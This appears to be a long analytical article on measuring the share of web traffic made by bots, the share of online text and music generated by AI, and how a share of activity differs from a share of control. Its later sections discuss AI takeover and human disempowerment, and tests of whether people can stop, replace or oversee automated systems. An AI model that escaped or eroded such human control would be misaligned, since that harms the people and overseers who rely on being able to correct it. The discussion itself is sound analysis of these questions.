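The dashboard certainly changed. On 20 May, two weeks before Prince's post, Cloudflare (2026) added a content filter to its chart of bots and humans, which let anyone select HTML and see a bot majority that the all-content figures had not shown. Prince was more careful in replies to the post. He wrote that the date of the crossover was unclear because the data was "a bit messy", but that bots were "clearly on the other side now", as Tom's Hardware reports. The second claim is well supported for HTML requests.

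The 2025 figures also weaken Prince's explanation that fast-growing agent traffic caused the crossover. The HTML share hardly rose above its 2025 average, so there was little increase to attribute to agents. Agent traffic could still have grown quickly if it replaced traffic from other bots.

### Other figures, and the readings since June

Thales's figure of 53% is for 2025 and comes from its security firm, Imperva. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts the 2024 share at 51%. According to Thales's *Bad Bot Report* (2026), bad bots alone made up 40% of traffic in 2025, which leaves 13% for harmless or useful bots.

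Imperva's 53% matches Cloudflare's HTML figure for 2 December 2025, but this is weak confirmation because the two companies measure different traffic. TechnologyChecker explains that Imperva counts traffic to the applications it protects, such as login pages and checkouts, where attacks concentrate. Companies with a serious bot problem are also more likely to buy bot protection. Cloudflare blocked or otherwise intervened in only 6% of its traffic in 2025, including requests its customers stopped for reasons of their own. A bad bot can get through without any intervention, so this 6% isn't directly comparable with Imperva's 40%. But a gap this large is a good reason not to apply Imperva's figure to the whole web.

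Newer figures for all content show a steady increase. According to TechnologyChecker, bots made 35.5% of requests to Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. The provisional figure for September was 36.2%.

Part of September's rise may not be real. The bot share jumped by about two percentage points on 24 September and stayed there, with jumps on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare had started to classify more requests as automated, since bots in unrelated countries would be unlikely to change their behaviour together. Cloudflare had begun retraining its detection model continuously a few weeks before, which makes this explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it. Continuous retraining will also make future trends harder to interpret, because the measured bot share can now rise when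 detection improves, even if bots send no more requests.

National figures vary even more. In June, bots made 76.6% of requests from Singapore, 49.4% from the United States and 11.8% from Mexico. Singapore has many data centres, and a bot run by a company elsewhere can send its requests from a server there. These figures reflect where servers are more than how people in each country use the web.

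Cloudflare's finance chief, Thomas Seifert, forecast in August that non-human traffic could be as much as 1,000 times human traffic in five years "if the current trends continue". TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) notes that Seifert admitted he had been wrong before. His forecast far exceeds the trend in Cloudflare's published shares. Across all content, there were 0.43 bot requests for each human request in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.55 a year later, an increase of 28%. At that rate, the ratio would reach about 1.9 in five more years. To reach 1,000, it would have to grow about 4.5-fold every year. Agents might cause growth that fast.

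### What kinds of bot they are

In Cloudflare's 2025 count of HTML requests, AI bots made an average of 4.2% of requests, ranging from 2.4% in early April to 6.4% in late June. This excludes Googlebot, which made another 4.5%. Cloudflare counted Googlebot separately because it gathers pages both for Google's search engine and for training AI. Including it would roughly double the AI share to 8.7%, still far below the 47.9% from "non-AI" bots.

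Even 8.7% could be too low, because an AI company's crawler that hides its identity may be counted as a non-AI bot, or as a human if its disguise is good enough.

Verified bots are easier to sort, because Cloudflare knows who runs them. In 2025 search engine crawlers made 40% of verified bot requests and AI crawlers made 20%. Another 13% came from bots that help sites rank higher in search results. Weiss reports that in the first quarter of 2026 search crawlers made 31.1%, AI crawlers 21.8% and monitoring bots, such as health checkers, 3.7%. The origin of Weiss's report is unclear, so its numbers need some caution, although its overall bot share of 30.5% agrees with TechnologyChecker's for the same quarter.

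Cloudflare (2025) sorts AI bots by purpose. Training bots collect text to build models, search bots find material for chatbots to draw on, and "user action" bots visit pages as part of a task someone has given an AI system. The third group is closest to what Prince meant by agents. Its traffic grew more than 21-fold between January and early December 2025, but from a very low base. At their peak, training bots made 32 times as many requests as user action bots. In TechnologyChecker's compilation, user action still accounted for only 3.7% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 47.6% for training and 38.9% for bots with mixed purposes.

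Agents' share of traffic looks much larger in another part of the same compilation. Claude-User, which fetches pages for people using Anthropic's AI model Claude, rose from below 3.1% of verified bot requests in May 2026 to 10.8% in June. TechnologyChecker thinks this was probably because Cloudflare began to verify the bot that month, not because its traffic suddenly multiplied. If so, the earlier verified-bot figures left out a large agent. By September its share had fallen to 5.7%, but it was still the third-busiest verified bot.

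Reclassifying traffic can also change the reported shares, even when the bots' behaviour stays the same. Cloudflare recently relabelled some of its past data, which raised the training share of AI crawling in August 2026 from 40.2% to 48.3% and cut the search share from 16.5% to 8.4%.

Attack bots don't apply for verification, so they are missing from these breakdowns of verified traffic. The HTML count also misses some of them, because attacks on APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, usually don't involve requesting a web page. Thales found that 27% of bot attacks in 2025 targeted APIs.

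### Do these companies exaggerate?

Cloudflare and Imperva both sell bot-management tools, so they benefit when website owners worry about bots. *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, accuses Prince of passing off a figure for HTML traffic as a fact about the whole internet in order to sell a system that charges AI companies for crawling. It adds that agents are the smallest of Cloudflare's categories of AI traffic, and that most AI traffic comes from training bots.

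The post is right about training bots and that Prince's claim was false as worded. It is less convincing about agents, given how much traffic Claude-User generates, and it doesn't show that Prince meant to deceive anyone. Cloudflare itself publishes the all-content figure that the post uses against it, and had warned readers in its 2025 review that the HTML shares would differ from those on Radar.

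Botcrawl's *Cloudflare Says Bots Are 57% of Web Traffic but They Are Wrong* also points to Cloudflare's sales interest, but argues that the true bot share is higher than 57% because Cloudflare's list of verified bots is short and well-disguised bots count as human. Disguised bots are a real problem, but the short list matters less, since a bot that isn't on it can still score below 30 and count as a bot. Botcrawl gives no estimate, and its website promotes a bot-monitoring product too.

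The companies are fairly open about their commercial interests. According to The Washington Times, Prince told NBC News that "bots don't click on ads" and suggested charging them for access. Imperva tells businesses that the real risk is unmanaged automation and they need controls to separate acceptable bots from harmful ones.

Cloudflare probably doesn't inflate the scores themselves, though outsiders can't confirm this without published error rates. Its customers use the same scores to decide whom to block, so labelling too many people as bots would turn away visitors those customers want. A sales interest could much more easily influence which number a company announces. TechnologyChecker used Cloudflare's data for the same month as Prince's post and reported that humans were still the majority. It crawls 29.9 million websites a month, so it also has a stake in how people see bots.

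## Working out how much online content is machine-generated

An article carries even less evidence of its origin than a page request does. Anyone can publish AI-written text under a human name, and no log records who or what wrote it. Researchers therefore rely on detectors, which look for patterns of wording that AI models use more often than people do.

Researchers also need a sample of the web. Most use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that scans the public web about once a month and stores copies of the pages. Its archive holds billions of pages but misses content behind logins, many social media platforms, and sites that block its crawler. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* notes that paywalled sites are among those that block the crawler. People presumably write the articles on these sites, so samples from Common Crawl may overstate AI's share.

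### Half of new articles

Graphite picked 55,400 English-language pages at random from Common Crawl. Each had at least 100 words, a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and hidden markup labelling it as an article. Graphite's software had also classified each page as an article or a listicle (an article written as a list). The sample therefore leaves out shop listings, company home pages and forum threads.

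Graphite then ran the articles through three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, and averaged the results. Articles written mostly by AI made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. The share has since stayed near 50%, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the last quarter of that year, and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. With roughly 3,000 articles per quarter, chance alone could shift each figure by nearly two points, which is enough to explain these small changes.

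This study replaced Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, published in October 2025, which used a single detector. The earlier version had AI-written articles overtaking human-written ones in November 2024. The new figures for AI's share are 3.3 points lower on average, and the change of detectors moved the date when that share passes 50% by about a year, to late 2025.

Graphite sells marketing services that help companies get found through search engines and chatbots. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* points out that a bleak picture of AI content helps that business. The detector companies, which gave Graphite access to their tools, also benefit from the attention. Graphite published the detectors' results but not the articles' URLs, so outsiders can't check individual cases. The best reason to take the estimate seriously is that it fits fairly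 well with a study by an organisation that has nothing to sell.

### New articles and all web pages

For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They checked the pages with Open Pangram, a free detector related to one of Graphite's. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

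Pew's 10% covers all the pages online at one moment, including many that are older than ChatGPT, while Graphite's 50% covers only articles published in one quarter. Both figures can be right, just as most cars on the road would still run on petrol if half of the new cars sold this year were electric.

The 35% figure falls in between because it covers everything published from late 2022 to July 2026, including the early months when AI text was rare. Graphite's shares average about 39% over the same period, assuming a steady rise between its published figures, so the two studies roughly agree on recent pages.

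Page type matters as well as age. Only 10–15% of the pages in Pew's samples carry a publication date, and these are probably more often news stories and blog posts than shop listings. The 35% figure therefore rests on at most 1,500 pages, and Pew Research Center warns that it describes dated content rather than the whole web. Signs of AI authorship also varied by kind of site in the first half of 2026, appearing on 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

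### Correcting for the detectors' mistakes

The earlier formula for errors in bot detection also works for AI text, rearranged to give the true share:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human texts (the false positive rate) and catches 95% of AI texts (the detection rate). If it flags 50% of all texts, the corrected AI share is (50 − 4.2) ÷ (95 − 4.2), or about 50%. The errors nearly cancel because the detector misses about as many AI texts as the number of human texts it wrongly flags.

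An observed share of 10% becomes 5.8 ÷ 90.8, or 6.4%, after correction. Most of the texts in this case are human-written, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms, and people would have written nearly four in ten of the flagged texts. A reported AI share of 10% therefore requires a much better detector than a reported share of 50%.

The 4.2% is the real false positive rate of the detector in Graphite's 2025 study, while the 95% is only for illustration. Graphite's three newer detectors did better. They wrongly flagged 1.4–1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and on average each missed less than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting for these errors lowers the latest estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%.

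An error rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set Open Pangram so that it flagged only 1% of human-written test texts. It flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. On pages that mixed English with another language, it flagged 28.5%, apparently because parts of website templates triggered it. Graphite avoided this problem by testing for false positives on old articles from its own sample.

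Older detectors can also miss text from newer AI models. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) used the free detector Binoculars to classify whole websites. Their system recognised nearly all the sites they made with Wix's AI website builder in 2025, but none of the 67 they made after Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026. Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67.

Detected AI text could therefore level off just because the detector misses more of the text from newer models. That is less likely for Graphite's plateau, since its detectors worked well on text from 2026 models, but Graphite only tested them on unedited articles.

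### A larger count, and a puzzle about the plateau

Visokay and colleagues applied this kind of correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, with separate error rates for different languages, page lengths and kinds of site. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The non-English figure is less certain because the detector caught only 36% of the AI text in a non-English test, so the correction had to estimate the rest.

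| Source | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages since ChatGPT | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | 32.8% |
| He and Govindan | New English websites written mostly by AI, early 2026 | at least 20.9% |

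The 10% and 32.8% figures are hard to reconcile, since both describe the stock of English pages in the same archive, a month apart, and rely on the same detector, Open Pangram. Missed AI text explains a little of the gap. If the detector catches 72% of AI text, as it did on one benchmark, and wrongly flags 1% of human text, correcting for both errors would raise Pew's 10% to about 13%. The treatment of short pages explains more. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of those in the archive. If none of the excluded pages contained AI text, their 32.8% would fall to about 19% of all pages.

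That still leaves a gap between 13% and 19%, which may come from how each study prepared the text. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard page elements, which could otherwise hide AI writing in the main text. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, between a tenth and a third is a fair summary for English.

The larger study also complicates Graphite's plateau. Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages rose by 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. A flat flow can still raise the stock, because the new pages contain more AI text than the old ones. Roughly:

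yearly rise in the stock's AI share = turnover × (flow's AI share − stock's AI share)

Turnover here means the pages added each year as a fraction of all pages. For English-only pages, the AI share of new content in Graphite's data was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the AI share of all pages, both before and after January 2025. If turnover had been constant, the AI share of all pages should have risen at about the same speed in both periods, but it rose by 6.7 points a year before January 2025 and 10.8 points a year afterwards.

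Turnover may have sped up. AI text may also still be spreading on pages that Graphite doesn't count, or on old pages rewritten with AI. A study by He and Govindan found many small businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, with websites written mostly by AI. The plateau Graphite found may well be real for articles, but it is poor evidence that AI writing has stopped spreading across the web.

### Text that people and AI write together

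All of these percentages come from sorting texts into two groups, human-written and AI-generated, although many writers now use AI for part of the work. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon Web Services, told Axios that the relationship was "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy".

The detectors Graphite used found few mixed articles. GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. These figures probably understate how common mixed writing is. In 2025, Graphite suspected that AI drafts edited by people might be more common than purely AI-written articles, and it hasn't tested how well the detectors handle them.

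The choice of detector can determine whether a text written partly by AI is classed as human or AI. Visokay and colleagues tried two free detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI, which typically supplied about 77% of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of them and Binoculars flagged 34.1%. The cut-off also affects the classification. Pew counted any page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), so its 10% includes pages that people wrote and AI edited heavily. Graphite generally required most of an article to be AI text.

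Detectors also assess only wording, so the AI share they report doesn't measure how much AI influenced the content. If a plumber dictates notes about frozen pipes and a chatbot writes them up, the result counts as AI text, even if every fact and piece of advice came from the plumber. A chatbot has more influence on a column when it tells the columnist what to argue, but the column counts as human text if the columnist writes it by hand.

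### From what is published to what is read

AI-written articles are much less common in search results than among new articles. In a separate study that Axios reported, Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search and 82% of those cited by the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity. The AI-written articles that appeared in Google tended to rank lower than those written by people.

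AI's share falls from 50% of new articles to 14% of those ranked by Google, but some of this fall may come from the articles' age rather than from Google filtering out AI writing. Search results can include articles from before ChatGPT, which would lower AI's share even if Google treated new human and AI articles alike.

In 2025, the researchers He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Of the sites they could classify in the results, 13.6% were mostly AI-written. Graphite found a similar share for Google, 14%, but counted articles rather than sites. Bing ranked the mostly AI-written sites only slightly lower than the others, with a median position of 12 against 11. Nearly two-thirds of the searches returned at least one mostly AI-written site in the top 20.

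Links between websites are another rough guide to what people see. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many others linked to them, giving more weight to links from well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most-linked group, which includes Wikimedia and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, which is mainly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least-linked groups accounted for 79% of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021.

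None of these studies counted readers, though Graphite and GPTZero's *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* both suggest that AI articles probably get less traffic than human ones. Most of the indirect evidence supports this, and AI's share of reading is probably well below half. An article with few readers can still have some influence, for instance if AI companies train new models on it.

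### Music: half of uploads, a sliver of listening

The music streaming service Deezer publishes figures for both uploads and streams of AI-generated music. AI-generated tracks first passed half of its daily uploads in June 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). In October, Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reported that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of uploads on peak days. Those tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams.

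Even 1–3% of streams may overstate how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Such fraud typically uses programs that play a track over and over to collect royalties. If 85% of the 1–3% were fraudulent too, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up only about 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

Listeners' tastes only partly explain AI music's small share of streams. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so people are less likely to come across them. AI music might do better on a service that recommended it. New tracks of any kind also have to compete with decades of older music. The figures leave out songs made with some AI help, which are harder to detect, according to Deezer's chief executive in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand*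 (2026).

AI music looks far more widespread when measured by how many listeners have it in their playlists. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One AI track among a thousand songs is enough to put someone in the 57%, just as one HFT firm on either side was enough to count a trade as involving HFT. AI music has therefore reached many listeners, most of whom probably don't know it, but the 1–3% figure shows that they play little of it.

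### The forecast of 90% by 2026

An often-cited forecast in this debate is that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Axios attributes it to a 2022 report from Europol, the EU's police agency. That report is probably the Europol Innovation Lab's *Facing reality? Law enforcement and the challenge of deepfakes*, which a University of Technology Sydney article on AI content lists as a reference (UTS, 2026). Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio, so a forecast in that report would presumably cover much more than text. Axios gives no method for the estimate and doesn't define "online content", so the forecast is hard to test exactly.

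With 2026 nearly over, no measurement comes close to 90%. About a quarter of web pages contain AI text, AI writes about half of new English articles, and AI tracks have peaked at about half of Deezer's uploads. Stat Significant cites a study by the production firms Kapwing and NeoMam Studios that put AI-made clips at 21% of YouTube's short videos. The closest estimate, 74.2% of new web pages in 2025, counts any page with at least some AI text.

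AI content has grown enormously from almost nothing in 2022, as forecast, but the amount is far below the forecast. At the recent pace of 8.1 percentage points a year, AI text would not reach 90% of web pages until about 2034, and it could do so only if AI's share of new and rewritten pages rose to at least 90%.

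## Telling a share of activity from a share of control

The finance writer Byrne Hobart doubts that even an accurate ratio of bots to humans is worth much. In *The Share of Bots to Humans is Rarely a Meaningful Metric*, published in Capital Gains in July 2026, he argues that the ratio means less as the number of bots grows. A month earlier, Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had announced that bots had overtaken people.

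The ratio of bot traffic to human traffic mixes at least three quantities: how many people use automation, how many of their tasks they can hand over, and how thorough the tools are. More thorough tools can raise the ratio even if the other two quantities stay the same. To answer one question from a person, an AI model may open many pages, including some that are off topic, and try several copies of a document before it finds one without a paywall. All of those page requests count as bot traffic.

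Online advertising works in a similar way. When a reader opens a news page, up to a dozen systems may each make an automatic decision about the ad, some as simple as "if someone views the page, show the ad". Hobart points out that people are still involved at other levels. A publisher whose ads fail to appear can complain to a person, and so can an airline whose ad for cheap flights appears beside a story about a plane crash.

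### The arithmetic of fan-out

Fan-out, the number of machine actions set off by one human decision, has a large effect on activity shares. Suppose people delegate a fraction *d* of their online errands to AI agents. An agent opens *k* pages for each errand, and a person doing the same errand by hand opens *h*. Then:

bot share = *dk* ÷ (*dk* + (1 − *d*)*h*)

If people delegate 1% of their errands to agents, and an agent opens 1,000 pages per errand while a person opens five, then for every 100 errands agents open 1,000 pages and people open 495. Bots would account for 67% of page views, even though people began every errand and did 99% of them themselves.

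The formula includes all three of Hobart's quantities. The first two, the share of people who use agents and the share of their errands they hand over, determine *d*. If both are 10% and everyone has the same number of errands, *d* is 1%. The third, thoroughness, is *k*. Doubling it to 2,000 pages raises the bot share from 67% to 80%, even if people delegate no more errands than before.

Estimates of *k* vary widely. Search Engine Land reported a talk in which Prince said that a shopper might go to five websites and an agent to 5,000, though he meant this as an illustration rather than a measurement. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a paper on how AI search agents treat websites, cites an audit in which one question to ChatGPT or Claude could trigger 10–40 fetches. A speaker on an IBM panel estimated that a research agent runs about 20 searches per query.

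The table keeps *h* at five pages. The right-hand column gives the fraction of errands people would have to delegate for bots to reach 57.5%, the figure Tom's Hardware reported for June 2026.

| Pages an agent opens | Bot share if people delegate 1% of errands | Delegation needed for a 57.5% bot share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 40% |
| 20 | 4% | 25% |
| 40 | 7% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | 91% | 0.14% |

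So a bot share of 57.5% could mean that people delegate two in five of their errands, or about one in 740. Cloudflare's actual figure is even harder to interpret, because most of the bots in its data are crawlers and other programs that aren't running errands for anyone.

The bot share can also stay low while people delegate more. According to the audit cited in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, AI services reuse a fetched page for about 10–15 minutes, so two people who ask about the same page in that time may cause only one request. An agent that bought from the first page it opened would need one request per errand. If people delegated 1% of errands to such agents, bots would make 0.2% of requests. Yet those agents would be deciding what to buy, while an agent that opens 1,000 pages might only give its user a list to choose from.

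More page requests don't necessarily mean more machine reasoning. In Hobart's example, a model asked how fast a car accelerates could work out the answer from the car's specifications or find a page where someone has already published it.

Trading has the same problem. In Hobart's example, one decision to buy 10,000 shares produces dozens of small trades, mostly with automated market makers, so in one sense more than 90% of the activity is automated. If software cuts the order into 100 trades of 100 shares, the human decision is one event out of 101, and machines carry out the other 99%.

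The errand formula also works for orders. Suppose an algorithm fills one order in ten by splitting it into 100 trades, and people fill each of the other nine with a single trade. Algorithms make 10 ÷ (10 + 0.9), or 92%, of the trades. But if the orders are all the same size, algorithms handle only 10% of the shares, because splitting an order doesn't create more shares. Web traffic has no unit equivalent to the share, because nobody records how many errands the requests serve.

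Hobart expects such ratios to keep rising, because automation makes a task cheaper and people then want more of it. If so, the ratio would rise whether people were keeping control or losing it, so a rise would be poor evidence for either.

That is a good argument against reading the ratio as a measure of lost control, but it doesn't show that people have kept control. In Hobart's comparison, a car depends on a far more complicated supply chain than a horse does, yet takes much less work to own. The car's owner also has less say over the supply of petrol than a rider has over where a horse grazes. People can gain convenience without gaining control, so we need a definition of control to tell which they have gained.

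### What it means to have control

Political scientists ran into similar trouble in the 1950s and 1960s, when they tried to work out who held power in American cities and in the US Senate. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl (1957) wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, even if every driver complies, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A police officer who sends the traffic down a side road does have power over the drivers.

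This gives a simple measure:

power = probability of the response if A acts − probability of the response if A does not act

Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher's threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99%, the teacher's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.98. If politely suggesting the book leaves the chance at 1%, the suggestion gives the teacher no power over it.

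By this definition, an actor can take part in every decision and have no power. Dahl and two colleagues had ranked 34 senators by how closely the outcomes of Senate votes matched each senator's own votes. Dahl realised that a "chameleon", who always guessed what the majority would do and voted the same way, would come out at the top. A trading program could be a chameleon too. If it makes exactly the trades its owner would have made by hand, it is involved in all of them but changes none.

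The number of people or events an actor affects is also a poor guide to power. As Dahl remarks, nobody would regard influence over 49 undergraduates as equal to influence over 49 senators. An actor's share of activity is misleading in the same way when a trade of ten shares counts as much as a trade of a million.

Dahl restricted the definition to relations among people, so applying it to software is an extension. The extension is fairly natural because the measure doesn't depend on what A intends, so a program can score highly whether or not it has intentions.

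In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz argued that Dahl and others, by looking only at who wins open decisions, missed the power to keep an issue from coming up at all. For example, a commission in Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, never blocked the mayor's proposals or made its own, which Dahl took as evidence that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike.

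Suppose an agent opens 1,000 pages, finds 200 suitable offers and shows its user three. The user makes every final choice, so a count of decisions gives the user 100% of the control, even though the agent ruled out 197 of the 200 offers. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* discusses a definition of control as the ability to narrow the range of possible outcomes, which covers what the agent did here.

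*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes the idea of hidden agenda-setting. It argues that Bachrach and Baratz failed to separate issues that someone covertly suppresses from issues that a society's general biases keep out of sight, and that their approach doesn't help empirical research. The criticism has some force. If a commission could be quiet because it is weak or because it is very strong, its silence doesn't show which. Hidden agenda-setting may be easier to study in software than in a city, because a company can record which options its agent found and which it left out.

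### The right to decide and the power to decide

The distinction economists draw between formal and real authority bears even more directly on automation. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less than the subordinate will often approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

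In their model, the boss learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed boss decides. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves the proposal. So:

chance that the subordinate really decides = (1 − *E*) × *e*

If the boss is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time, the subordinate really decides in 72% of cases. If the boss becomes busier and is informed only 2% of the time, that share rises to 88%, even though the boss has the same rights as before.

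How much the boss loses depends on how often the boss and the subordinate want the same thing. If they prefer the same option 90% of the time, a subordinate who decides 72% of cases picks something the boss wouldn't have chosen in about 7% of all cases. If they agree half the time, that share rises to 36%. Handing real authority to a machine is therefore much less of a problem when its choices closely match what people want.

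Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who lets a subordinate go ahead and can reverse the decision later, at a cost. Stepping in makes sense only when the mistake would cost more than reversing it. They compare this to impeaching a president or taking over a badly run company. Similarly, if switching off a program costs its owner $50,000, the owner will put up with any mistake that costs less than that. A less expensive way to step in gives the owner more control, even if nobody uses it.

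The model's reason for bosses to leave subordinates alone probably doesn't apply to most software. People who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good ideas, but an order-slicing program runs the same way however often its owner overrules it, so people can supervise it closely without that drawback.

### Does machine power take power away from people?

Machines could gain power without people losing any. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over someone, in roughly Dahl's sense, from power to do things. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer, the money earned from it lets the researcher do more, and better health lets other people do more too. But when one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses power.

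Bales uses this to reject a simple argument that AI will disempower people. The argument assumes that AI systems will gain power and that any gain in power is someone else's loss. But the systems might gain only the power to do things, and the second assumption holds only for illegitimate power over others. People could similarly mistake a share of activity for a share of control, since machines can do more of a task without having power over anyone.

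Even power over others can be harmless. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit. The forms of disempowerment that concern Bales are more serious:

- **Domination.** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation.** People lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter or form social connections.
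- **Disenfranchisement.** Humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

None of these has much to do with who sends the most page requests. A person whose agent handles all their shopping may have more time to build a good life. Someone who does everything by hand could still be dominated, for instance if an AI system decided whether they could have a bank account and they had no way to appeal.

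### Four tests of control

Taken together, these ideas suggest four questions to ask about any automated activity:

1. Who sets the aim?
2. Who can stop or replace the machine, and at what cost?
3. Who keeps the proceeds and the rights?
4. What would change if the machine's choices changed?

An investor who tells a program to buy 10,000 shares by the end of the day has decided nearly everything that matters about the purchase. But some aims leave more open than others. Bales contrasts a trading system that has a minute to advise on one trade with a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limits on when or how. Even if a person set both aims, the second system would have far more left to decide.

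The question also doesn't cover where the aim came from. Dahl describes a company president whose every new policy wins immediate compliance. An investigation then finds that the head of sales had suggested each one. A user who approves whatever an agent proposes may be in the same position. Other people also may not share an aim that one person sets. Bales notes that a small group could use AI to seize power from everyone else. Most people would then lose control even though the machines were pursuing human aims throughout.

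**Who can stop or replace the machine, and what would people lose if they did?** The answer should include the loss of the machine's work. A shop can switch off its pricing software in seconds, but it loses much more by doing so if none of its staff still know how to set prices. Being able to switch to another program matters as much as being able to turn the current one off.

Even an easy-to-use off switch doesn't help much if people don't know when to press it. Counting how often people intervene isn't a very good measure of their control either. Aghion and Tirole warn that the number of times a boss overrules a subordinate is misleading, because subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be refused. If nobody has overruled a program for a year, it may be doing what its owners want, or its owners may have stopped checking.

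**Who keeps the proceeds and the rights?** Owning an asset normally gives the owner the right to decide how to use it. Proceeds matter too, because money helps with almost any goal. When a trading program makes a profit, the money belongs to the firm, which can spend it or withdraw it from the program. The program can't save its profits and use them to gain more influence.

Still, ownership is an unreliable sign of control. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over a company's board, that the top executives may dominate the board, and that the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. A child who receives the income from a trust fund may have no say in how the trustees invest it. Conversely, software that ranks news articles could shape what millions of people read without keeping any of the revenue.

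**What would change if the machine's choices changed?** This is Dahl's measure applied to software. It compares the program's results with those that a different program, or a competent person, would have produced. If a rival's order-slicing program would have bought the same 10,000 shares for almost the same price, the original program's choices made little difference.

The answer depends on what replaces the original program. A random program might have bought the shares at a terrible price, which would make the original look far more important. The comparison is also often impossible to observe. Dahl admits that the records needed to measure power properly probably don't exist even for the US Senate, where much happens in public. With software, people can sometimes make the comparison by giving two programs similar orders and seeing what each does.

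However, a large effect isn't enough for control. A faulty traffic light can change the route of every car in a town, but an engineer can fix it that afternoon. Estimating a control share therefore requires both the second and fourth tests.

### Weighting choices by their stakes

Software's share of activity can differ greatly from its share of control. In a hypothetical case, a person decides to put $1,000,000 into a company's stock. Software then makes 100 choices about when and where to buy, each of which changes the total cost by $2.

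| | Person | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Number of choices | 1 | 100 |
| Share of choices | 1% | 99% |
| Money settled | $1,000,000 | $200 |
| Share of money settled | 99.98% | 0.02% |

Software makes 99% of the choices but determines what happens to about 0.02% of the money. Its share of control is probably even lower, because the investor could have cancelled the order partway through or used another broker's program.

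Putting the software's share at 0.02% overstates the investor's control a little, because it counts the full $1,000,000 as the investor's. Dahl's measure would count only the difference that the investor's decision made. If the investor was choosing between two similar companies and the choice made a difference of $10,000, the software's $200 would be about 2% of the total that depended on a choice. If the two companies' shares had performed almost identically and the investor's decision had made a difference of only $200, the software's share would be half.

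The software's share of control depends heavily on what people would otherwise have done. In most investments, choosing what to buy probably matters much more than a few dollars of trading costs, so that share would still be small. But a human decision does not necessarily control all the money that passes through it.

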